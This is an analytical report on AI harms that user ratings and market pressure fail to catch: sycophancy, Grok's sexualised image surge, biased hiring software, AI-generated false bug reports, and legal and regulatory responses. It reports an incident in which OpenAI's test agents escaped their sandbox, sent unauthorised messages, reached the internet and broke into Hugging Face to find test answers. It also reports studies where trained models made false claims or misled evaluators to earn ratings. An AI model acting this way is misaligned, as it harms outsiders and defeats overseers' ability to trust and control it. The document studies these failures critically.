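Companies and their customers can look for unnoticed failures in several ways, but none of them reaches every kind of harm.

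| Check | Harm that appears after the rating | Harm visible only across many users | Harm that takes expertise to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after the outcome | Yes, if the user learns the outcome | Only if the company also compares groups | No, unless somebody explains the outcome |
| Automatic tests | Yes, if somebody has written the right test | Sometimes, if they compare many answers | Yes, if somebody has written the right test |
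| Expert audit | Yes, if the expert can foresee it | Rarely | Yes |
| Professional buyers who measure | Yes | Yes, among their own staff | Only if they employ the experts |

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing a language model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. The simulation didn't include the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant couldn't earn a higher score by raising false hopes.

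The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
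|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first rating would have found no clear difference between the two versions, because a gap of 0.05 is well within chance with about 100 people in each group. After people learned the outcome, they rated the version that had been slightly ahead more than a full point lower than the other. In the training simulations, the version trained on immediate ratings also began producing false claims that products met customers' requirements.

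This method suits harm that appears late, but the researchers made the harm unusually easy to see by telling buyers whether the television was 8K, which a real buyer might never notice. People who didn't buy learned nothing more, so someone the assistant had talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to lower their rating. Waiting also doesn't help users who never discover their mistake, such as the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs.

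The company can simulate the outcome instead of waiting a year for the founder's tax bill, but this works only if the simulator uses the correct threshold. If it makes the same mistake as the chatbot, it will predict no bill. Liang and colleagues point out that such errors at least give the chatbot no reason to mislead people, since its answers can't change them. The mistake would persist, but it wouldn't be rewarded.

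**Automatic tests.** A program can compare a chatbot's report of a booking with the booking system's message and catch a false confirmation before the user sees it. Tests of code can work just as well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actually being correct, which for programs meant passing all of the about 34 tests per problem, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Training that rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests had produced code that fooled people. The protection depends on what the tests cover, so code that adds names to a database can pass every test of whether it works and still be open to attack.

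Companies also have to check that a detector works on the faults their own models have. Wen and colleagues tested a method for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

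Automatic tests of a chatbot can also miss failures that arise when people use it. In Bean and colleagues' study, a model's scores on medical exam questions were mostly unrelated to how well people did with its help. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. The researchers therefore recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before release.

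**Expert audit.** An accountant who read the founder's reply would spot the wrong threshold at once, and an insurance broker would question the policy. But experts may have to read many replies to find a fault. If a fault occurs in a fraction *f* of answers, an auditor must read about 3/*f* randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault in one answer in 1,000, that is 3,000 answers, and the auditor must recognise the fault on sight. Time pressure could prevent this, as it did for many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

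Expertise also does little to help people notice harm that shows up only as an average. An experienced adviser might read the pricing advice that costs businesses 3% of their revenue and find it sensible. Discovering the loss requires comparing businesses that followed the advice with those that didn't.

**Professional buyers.** A company with hundreds of programmers can make that kind of comparison. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a firm that sells such measurements. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing their code, the bugs per developer, and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer who finishes more work each week has good reason to press thumbs-up, but only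 someone who looks at the whole team's figures can see the extra reviews and repairs.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the increase, because nobody assigned AI tools to teams at random. The teams that adopted them fastest may also have been under the most pressure to release software quickly. A large employer could settle the question by giving a tool to randomly chosen teams and withholding it from the rest, but withholding AI has become hard. In METR's follow-up, one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

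## Failures that land on people who are not users

An employer that measures how AI affects its teams is looking for harm to its own business and has little reason to look for harm to outsiders. If a chatbot suggests that a founder phone a rival's customers about their boilers, those customers have no account with the chatbot company, so they can't press thumbs-down or cancel a subscription. Most would never learn that a chatbot had suggested the call.

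### Why the loss is missing from the data

The founder could mark the advice down on their behalf. Let *b* be what the advice gains her, *h* what it costs other people, and *α* the weight she gives to their losses, from 0 if she ignores them to 1 if she minds them as much as her own. She likes the advice if *b* > *αh*, and it does more harm than good if *h* > *b*. Both conditions hold when

*αh* < *b* < *h*.

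Suppose the customers pay £2,000 for needless inspections, and she keeps £500 of that after paying for labour and fuel. She will like the advice unless *α* is above 0.25.

The condition has the same form as the one for flattery, but a later rating doesn't help, because the founder never pays for the inspections. If the company asked her for another rating after a year, it would learn only that she had made money.

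A/B tests can miss this harm even when the victims use the product. Suppose a social network gives half its users a new image editor, and they use it to alter photographs of other people. Some of the people in those photographs are upset and use the network less. They are equally likely to be in either half, so activity falls equally in both, and the test detects only the extra activity of the people who enjoy the editor.

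### When the user wants the harmful output

A similar failure occurred on X, Elon Musk's social network, though no controlled test measured it. In December 2025, his company xAI let everyone on X edit images with its chatbot, Grok. People asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok's public account posted the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader definition and estimated about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000,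 so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

People had warned about the problem months earlier. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that users noticed Grok complying with requests to undress women, and that one post about it in June 2025 got more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Much of this account comes from former employees, some anonymous, and xAI didn't answer the reporters' questions.

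In January 2026, women whose pictures Grok had altered protested on X, and outside researchers began counting such images. One researcher, Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, eight days after the surge began and about seven months after the widely read post. It limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People could also still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its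 website. According to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX*, Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still made such images even when they told it that the people shown hadn't consented.

Users' reactions gave the company no reason to stop. X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, without mentioning the images. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of Grok's app between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot, which would increase with time spent altering strangers' photographs.

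The scandal may not have caused all of this growth. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) puts Grok's share of the US market at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December 2025 and 17.8% in January 2026. Grok was already growing quickly before the surge, and the publicity may have attracted people who had no interest in making sexualized images. But a manager who saw only these figures would have concluded that the product was doing well.

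Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. In its complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The company, which now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, says it tightened protections promptly when it learned of the misuse. If the former employees are right about the earlier warnings, that claim is hard to reconcile with them. SpaceX has also sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Those users share the blame, but suing them doesn't explain why Grok complied with their requests.

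### When the harm is a by-product

These failures can cause harm that nobody wants. An employer that buys software to sort job applications wants a good shortlist quickly. If the software wrongly marks down older applicants, the employer sees only the applicants who made the shortlist.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, in 2023. He alleges that its tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Applicants can't switch the screening features on or off, but some of the employers who are Workday's customers can, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

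An applicant can hardly discover this kind of discrimination alone. Suppose software passes 25% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones. An older person who applies for 20 jobs would get past the screening four times on average, instead of five. Luck alone often makes a bigger difference. As with the bad pricing advice, only a comparison of many cases would reveal the gap, and only Workday and its customers have the records.

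A lawsuit can combine the claims of people who couldn't prove anything separately. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday objected that its tools might affect people differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge replied that the applicants shared one injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms. Workday also said the group might include hundreds of millions of people. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge didn't accept this as a reason not to notify them.

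Notifying them still took a long time. In February 2026 the applicants' lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb announced that people aged 40 and over had until 7 March to join the lawsuit (*Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026). The court ruled again in June, on Workday's motion to dismiss the case, but lawyers at Duane Morris stressed that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court hadn't decided whether the software discriminates, and no judgment required Workday to change anything.

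The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley but had brought no case of its own about employers' use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Employers' satisfaction played no visible part in exposing the alleged problem. Employers may become more curious now that lawyers are warning them about the case, as Maynard Nexsen did in *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026).

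The volunteers who maintain open-source software have readily noticed the harm to them. Curl is a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and from 2019 its developers paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Chatbots made it easy to write an expert-looking report of a flaw that didn't exist. Sending one took a few minutes and might earn a reward, but somebody at curl had to work out what was wrong with it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the false reports took "a serious mental toll" and that debunking them sometimes took a long time.

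Stenberg stopped cURL's bug bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that people could still report flaws from February, but without payment. The victims changed their own rules, and Goodin (2026), in *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*, quotes Stenberg as saying that it was "not in our power" to change the senders or their machines. The new rule also takes money away from people who find real flaws.

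A few senders might have blamed the chatbot when curl rejected their reports, which would make the false report a noticed failure for them too. But a sender who loses only a few minutes has little reason to complain and can try again.

AI also helped curl. According to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Anthropic has since offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. This may help maintainers find flaws before anyone else reports them, but it doesn't stop people from sending bad reports. A chatbot company that wanted to reduce the burden on maintainers would have to distinguish good reports from bad ones, which the maintainers themselves are best able to do.

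### When an agent harms outsiders on the way to its goal

OpenAI tests how well its AI agents can attack computer systems, so that it knows what safeguards they need. In July 2026, agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to find answers to the test. OpenAI was the only user involved, and it hadn't asked the agents to attack real systems.

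Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion, which began around 11 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected the intrusion and that an autonomous AI system was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring did not flag unusual activity until 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

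OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

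OpenAI then isolated its tests more strictly, restricted internet access, expanded its monitoring and delayed some training. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July that the new controls would slow its research. The company says the incident didn't affect ChatGPT users' data or the products they used, so they had nothing to rate.

The agents were trying to earn a high score on the test, and that score was something like a user's rating. Damage to Hugging Face didn't lower it. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced some forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more willing to look for answers in places they weren't allowed to. As with users' ratings, training makes a harmful shortcut more common if the shortcut tends to raise the score and nobody deducts points for harm to other people.

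This case is a poor guide to everyday products. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The victim was also a technology company that could detect and investigate an intrusion. A small firm with no security staff might have taken much longer to notice.

### What Facebook measured

These cases don't show how much business a company loses by protecting outsiders, but Facebook measured something close to this in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) uses an internal summary and accounts from employees to describe a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)".

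Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad". The researchers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and had the news feed show those posts less prominently. People saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" (visits).

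The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, while visits and time spent didn't fall. Facebook approved this weaker version.

The survey question is the most useful part for a chatbot company. Facebook's ordinary signals measured what held people's attention, but users gave a different answer when Facebook asked them about the world. They evidently knew something about harm to others that Facebook couldn't learn from their clicks. A chatbot company could likewise ask some users whether an answer was fair to everyone it affected. The founder might say no and still make the calls. That response would be only an opinion, though, and the rival's customers might disagree.

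The published account omits the size of the fall in visits, so nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the company gave up a large benefit to avoid a trivial loss. The model may also have demoted some harmless posts that people missed. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changed the news feed solely because of time spent. That can be true even if lost visits were enough to rule out the stronger version.

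Similar evidence has since come from academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 American election. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* summarises an experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Those people saw substantially less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, but they also clicked and reacted less. Facebook later tried to reduce the distribution of political content, as *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* notes. The election study confirms that a cleaner feed can reduce activity, but it doesn't always, since Facebook's weaker version did not reduce visits.

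### Reputation with everyone else

A company also has reasons to care about people who don't use its product. They may become customers later, and its staff, investors and business partners read the news. X restricted Grok within days of a worldwide outcry, and xAI started recruiting more safety staff afterwards. OpenAI accepted slower research even though none of its customers had lost anything. These decisions would be hard to explain if the companies had no concern for outside opinion or for what governments might do.

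But in both cases the company had received warnings from its own staff and didn't fully act on them until the harm was public. An incident that stays private also can't damage a company's reputation. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during tests in more than 80 cases but had made only 27 public. These are allegations, and many of the incidents may have been minor. OpenAI had said in late July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. It also objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI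 company has found.

Grok's figures raise a further doubt, because they show that a product can become notorious and more popular in the same month. Bad publicity helps most when it upsets customers or people who can influence them. Many of the women in Grok's images used X and could have left, but leaving wouldn't have removed the pictures, and it would have made it harder for them to find out about new ones.

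X also concentrated its fixes where the public could see the failures. It put the tightest limits on the account that posted images publicly, where victims, journalists and researchers could find them, and restricted the separate app less. A woman whose colleague makes such an image privately may never know it exists.

### Who can make themselves heard

Before anyone can complain to the right company, they have to know that they have been harmed and that its product was involved.

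| Who bears the harm | Do they know about it? | Can they tell which product was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| People in images Grok posted on X | Often, because the posts were public | Yes, Grok's own account posted them |
| People in images made privately | Only if someone shows them | Rarely |
| Rejected job applicants | They know about the rejection but not its cause | Sometimes, if the application form names the software |
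| Curl's maintainers | Yes | They can often recognise AI writing, but seldom which chatbot produced it |
| Hugging Face | Yes, through its own monitoring | An AI system at once, OpenAI's agents some days later |
| The rival's customers | No, they think the inspection was necessary | No |

When a chatbot flatters a user who then refuses to apologise to their partner, the partner is in much the same position as a rejected applicant. The partner knows about the quarrel but probably doesn't know that a chatbot's replies favoured the user.

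Even people who know all about a failure may not complain if they lost little. Let *h* be what one person has lost, *p* the chance that a complaint will recover it, and *c* the time, money or stress that complaining takes. Complaining is worthwhile for that person's own benefit only if *ph* > *c*. A firm that loses £1 million to a fault will hire a lawyer, but if a million people lose £1 each, hardly any of them will spend an hour on the phone about it, even though the total loss is the same.

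Others can then speak for the people harmed who are not users. Because Grok posted in public, researchers could turn scattered images into a total that newspapers and governments could use. More than a dozen people have also sued over images of themselves, and state attorneys general have sued on behalf of their residents. Mobley's lawyers are pooling the claims of applicants who have never met. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September 2026 to stop its agents from hacking again, though OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California also wants the court to order changes to the company's practices (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

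A company can hear a complaint and still reject it. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. She knows what happened, which product was used and how to attract attention. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't violate anyone's right to privacy.

A chatbot company could make complaining easier by opening a reporting form to people without accounts and having someone read the reports. This would help curl's maintainers or a woman who has found a picture of herself. The rival's customers wouldn't use the form, since they believe the founder did them a favour. To find harm like theirs, the company would have to examine the chatbot's advice by sampling conversations and asking reviewers who else would be harmed if the user followed it.

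## Which kinds commercial pressure can remove

A company needs a reason to pay reviewers to look for harm to strangers. Optimists about AI think that wanting to keep customers is reason enough for companies to fix most of their products' faults.

### The case for the market

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but to spread slowly, because a business that gives a job to an AI system bears the consequences of its mistakes. The business will trust the system with important work only after the system has done less important work well. In their view, poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop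 as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise, which took more risks and had worse safety results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

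For a chatbot, the argument would be roughly that after her business runs out of cash, the founder remembers that the chatbot called her plan exceptional and switches to a rival that would have warned her. The company sees people leave, finds out why, and makes its chatbot more candid. This process seemed to work quickly when OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days.

The two authors expect control of AI to come mostly from market forces, with regulation filling the gaps. They write that unregulated markets often fail because consumers find it hard to judge whether a product is safe. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Regulation also played a part in the self-driving example, since Cruise fell behind largely after losing its licence. And many of the people endangered by an unsafe self-driving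 car are pedestrians, who aren't its maker's customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the car failed, and if it did, the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is harder to trace a user's loneliness or anger to a news feed, and researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A false booking confirmation is like a car crash because the user discovers the failure on arriving at the restaurant and finding no table. The harm from flattery is harder to trace, as with a news feed, because quarrels and bad business plans have many causes.

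Their later writing moves further in this direction. A guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists the harms of sycophancy among the developments that surprised most observers. It adds that resilience, society's ability to cope with harms it didn't foresee, matters for such diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes. They are also less sure that reliability will arrive by itself than the slogan about business sense suggests. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper they wrote with others, which recommends that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

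The guide's central claim is that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves time to step in. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could reject them. One could call a test with a route to the internet a kind of deployment, but customers can't influence it.

### Five premises

For customers to get a fault repaired, five things have to be true.

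1. The failure costs the paying customer something.
2. The customer perceives the cost.
3. The customer's reaction reaches the company.
4. Repair pays.
5. Repair is technically possible.

The argument needs all five, and the four kinds of failure meet them to very different degrees.

| Premise | Noticed failure | Rewarded failure | Unnoticed failure | Third-party failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the paying customer something | Yes | Yes, usually later | Yes | Seldom |
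| Customer perceives the cost | Yes | Seldom, though they see the behaviour | No, or too late | Sometimes, as somebody else's cost |
| Reaction reaches the company | Usually, after a delay | Yes, but as approval | Rarely | Rarely |
| Repair pays | Usually | Often not | Only if somebody exposes the fault | Usually only under outside pressure |
| Repair is possible | Usually | In part | Often, once somebody finds the fault | In part |

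The second premise is least likely to hold when a harm is small and builds up slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to detect that three weeks with a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. No participant could have noticed such a small difference and attributed it to the chatbot.

Whether repair pays is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose *n* paying customers meet a fault in a year, a share *s* of them notice it and blame the chatbot, and a share *l* of those leave because of it. Each departure costs the company a profit of *m*. The repair costs *K*, and it also loses the company *G* in profit from customers who liked the product better with the fault. The company gains

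*n* × *s* × *l* × *m* − *K* − *G*.

As an invented example, suppose a company has a million customers, earns an annual profit of $100 from each, and would spend $100,000 to repair a fault. If 20% of customers notice a broken table and 2% of those leave, the fault costs the company $400,000 a year, and repairing it brings a net gain of $300,000. If only one customer in 1,000 discovers a wrong tax threshold and 2% of those leave, the loss is $2,000, so the repair costs more than it saves. Now suppose flattery annoys as many customers as the broken table, and 2% of those leave, but a franker chatbot would drive away 1% of all customers. *G* is then $1 million, and the repair loses the company $700,000.

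The formula leaves out the size of the customer's loss. The founder might lose $50 or her business because of a wrong tax threshold, and the larger loss changes the company's incentive only if it makes her more likely to leave or to trace the loss to the error.

The way a company charges affects *m* and *G*. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued use even when the customer would be better off using the product less. Under a flat monthly fee, long conversations use computing power without bringing in extra money, so the company has reason to want renewals rather than hours of chat. However, flattery may well encourage customers to renew.

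The fifth premise fails most clearly for some third-party failures, because a chatbot often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and only the person who asked for it knows which. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the chatbot, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. The founder's telephone script is easier to judge, since she tells the chatbot what the calls are for. If she asked only for a friendly message offering boiler inspections, the rival's customers would have to rely on consumer-protection law.

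### When somebody else pays

These premises concern the paying customer, who often isn't the person chatting. Suppose an airline puts a chatbot on its website. A passenger insists that his ticket is refundable, the chatbot wrongly agrees, and he gives it the highest rating. The airline then has to pay the refund or argue with him. Because the airline notices the failure and bears its cost, it will demand a chatbot that doesn't give in when passengers insist on something false.

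Medicine has a similar protection, because doctors have reasons to distrust a chatbot that always agrees with them. According to the guide on AI as Normal Technology, about 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A second opinion that always agrees is useless to them. Doctors also face malpractice suits and professional codes, so they can be penalized when a patient is harmed. A patient who asks the same chatbot at home has none of these reasons.

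Professional buyers can also test for failures that individuals can't see. Suppose an AI agent completes a task correctly nine times in ten. A person who tries it twice will probably be satisfied. A company that runs the task ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one that runs it thousands of times a day will know the failure rate quite precisely.

But buying on behalf of others doesn't always help. An employer that chooses an assistant by asking staff which one they like will favor one that praises them. Developers who buy access to a model want whatever suits their product, so a firm that builds accounting software wants errors caught, while one that builds an AI companion wants people to come back. Advertisers pay for attention, and flattery doesn't hurt them unless a scandal appears beside their advertisement.

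To satisfy the accountants, a company that sells one model to all these buyers might make it franker for everyone. But it can also sell them different versions or let each buyer adjust the same one. Pressure from professional buyers therefore protects consumers only to the extent that the two groups get similar products, and nobody seems to have measured how similar those products are.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

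OpenAI measured a drop in sycophancy of more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5. However, GPT-4o was an easy model to improve on, since OpenAI had to withdraw an earlier version of it for being too sycophantic.

Independent tests show that the problem remains. A short user profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, though barely in Claude 4.6 Opus. In Naveed and Fain's study, an instruction to put accuracy first was enough to make GPT-5.4-mini much firmer with mistaken users, so the model could be franker than it usually was. Participants found the accurate version less respectful, which suggests why a company might not ship it.

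Developers' figures also deserve some caution because outsiders can't check them. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system for $916. Google hadn't released the instructions, code or logs, and they called the announcement "effectively a press release". They wanted academics, nonprofits and governments to carry out such evaluations. OpenAI's sycophancy figures have the same weakness, since they come from its own grading of private conversations. Publishing those conversations would be hard, but OpenAI could let an outside researcher run the grader on a fresh set.

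Customer pressure explains only part of GPT-5's improvement. Complaints about GPT-4o presumably persuaded OpenAI that flattery was worth measuring, but ChatGPT kept the milder flattery of the previous version until GPT-5 replaced that version. Many customers then persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. They may have wanted its warmth and not its flattery, but it is hard to call this steady commercial pressure for frankness.

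### Whether the market is enough

Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers have little incentive to reduce flattery that keeps people coming back. They expect the harm to grow as chatbots replace some human conversation. They cite surveys showing that nearly a third of American teenagers talk to AI instead of people about serious matters, and that nearly half of adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. They want regulators to treat sycophancy as a separate category of harm and suggest requiring companies to audit models for it before release.

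Their experiments are good evidence of the incentive but don't test the market itself, because nobody watched people choose between rival subscriptions over a year, influenced by friends' advice and newspaper stories. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew is better evidence, because real users came back to it more often, until other users complained publicly.

A defender of markets can reply that OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable without a law on sycophancy forcing it to, and lost some popularity by doing so. Companies care about their reputations, and professional buyers want correct answers. Competition could push companies further, because if a large minority of people want frank advice, a company can profit by selling it to them, as do personal trainers whose clients pay them to be strict.

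Anderson and colleagues describe how such a product might work. Users could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would give a short reason whenever it disagreed, and the user could always overrule it. The ordinary chatbot could stay as it is for tasks like coding and summarising, where users' immediate approval is a reasonable guide to quality. Giving users this control answers the complaint that frankness means imposing a company's values on everyone.

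However, a buyer can't easily tell a real coach from a flatterer with a stern manner. Anderson and colleagues also warn that a new setting won't keep working if the underlying model has learned to seek approval. They want companies to disclose what each mode is trained to achieve and to repeat the same tests after every major update. Companies could do this voluntarily, but those with the worst results would be the least likely to. The reply therefore works best with standards or tests from outside the market that buyers can trust.

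Cheng and colleagues are probably right about the word "alone", and Narayanan and Kapoor say little that contradicts them. The case for new regulation is less settled. GPT-5's improvement followed bad publicity and a company's own testing, which suggests that pressure short of a law can have some effect, but doesn't show how long that effect will last.

### Making a hidden fault visible

Outside pressure can move a failure from one kind to another by changing which of the premises hold. A published test can change whether the second premise holds. If a trusted organisation tested chatbots' tax answers each month and published the error rates, the founder still couldn't tell whether her own threshold was right. But she could see that one chatbot gets thresholds wrong three times as often as another, and pay for the better one. She would then notice the failure in the product, even though she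 couldn't notice it in a single answer.

Publishing test scores is harder to use against flattery, because someone who likes flattery may read a high score as a recommendation. It works better if the test measures what users lose, such as the share of doomed business plans that a chatbot praises. A company can also train its model to pass a known test while the model still flatters people in conversations unlike the test. The simulated chatbots that misled only susceptible users passed most of the public tests. An auditor would need to keep some prompts secret and imitate the users most at risk.

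Published research can reach people with more power than a customer. In December 2025, state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* for the claim that RLHF favours answers that match a user's beliefs, and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update for the danger of relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The paper was two years old by then and had given nobody outside the field much reason to change chatbots, but it helped the attorneys general explain why they blamed the companies' training methods.

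The letter came from 42 attorneys general, from both Republican- and Democratic-leaning states and territories, but California's was not among them, according to the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). It made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several of the demands correspond closely to a premise that does not hold for failures that users reward or don't notice.

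| What the letter asks companies to do | Premise it would help to meet |
|---|---|
| Tell users promptly if they received potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answers | The customer perceives the cost |
| Keep a warning on the screen where people type | The customer perceives the cost |
| Provide complaint channels, test that they work, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy | The reaction reaches the company |
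| Keep decisions about safety separate from revenue, and judge managers partly on safety | Repair pays |
| Test models before release and let independent auditors examine them | Somebody finds the fault, so repair becomes possible |

Telling users about the AI's mistakes would have the most direct effect. The Claude users who thanked it for confirming a false belief gave it high ratings, and a message explaining the mistake might have changed some of their minds. It might also have made others angry at the company, and a few would have sought legal advice. Companies have little reason to send such messages unless they have to. The permanent warning is cheaper but probably weaker, since in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from its influence.

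A letter can't compel anyone to do these things, but the attorneys general enforce laws against defective products and deceptive business practices. They wrote that companies that failed to add safeguards might be breaking those laws.

### Making a profitable fault costly

Lawsuits can change the fourth premise. In the earlier example, a franker chatbot lost the company $700,000 a year. Suppose that flattery also seriously harms ten of its million customers each year, and that each has a 10% chance of winning $2 million in court. The expected cost is $2 million a year, so if frankness prevents these harms, it gains the company an expected $1.3 million a year overall. Damages depend on how badly a fault hurts someone, so they can be large even when few customers notice the fault and cancel. The law can therefore give a company a reason to repair a failure that almost all of its customers enjoy.

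The best-known suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denies responsibility. The suit was filed a few weeks after GPT-5's release, so it can't explain why that model was less sycophantic, although the threat of such suits may have influenced later models.

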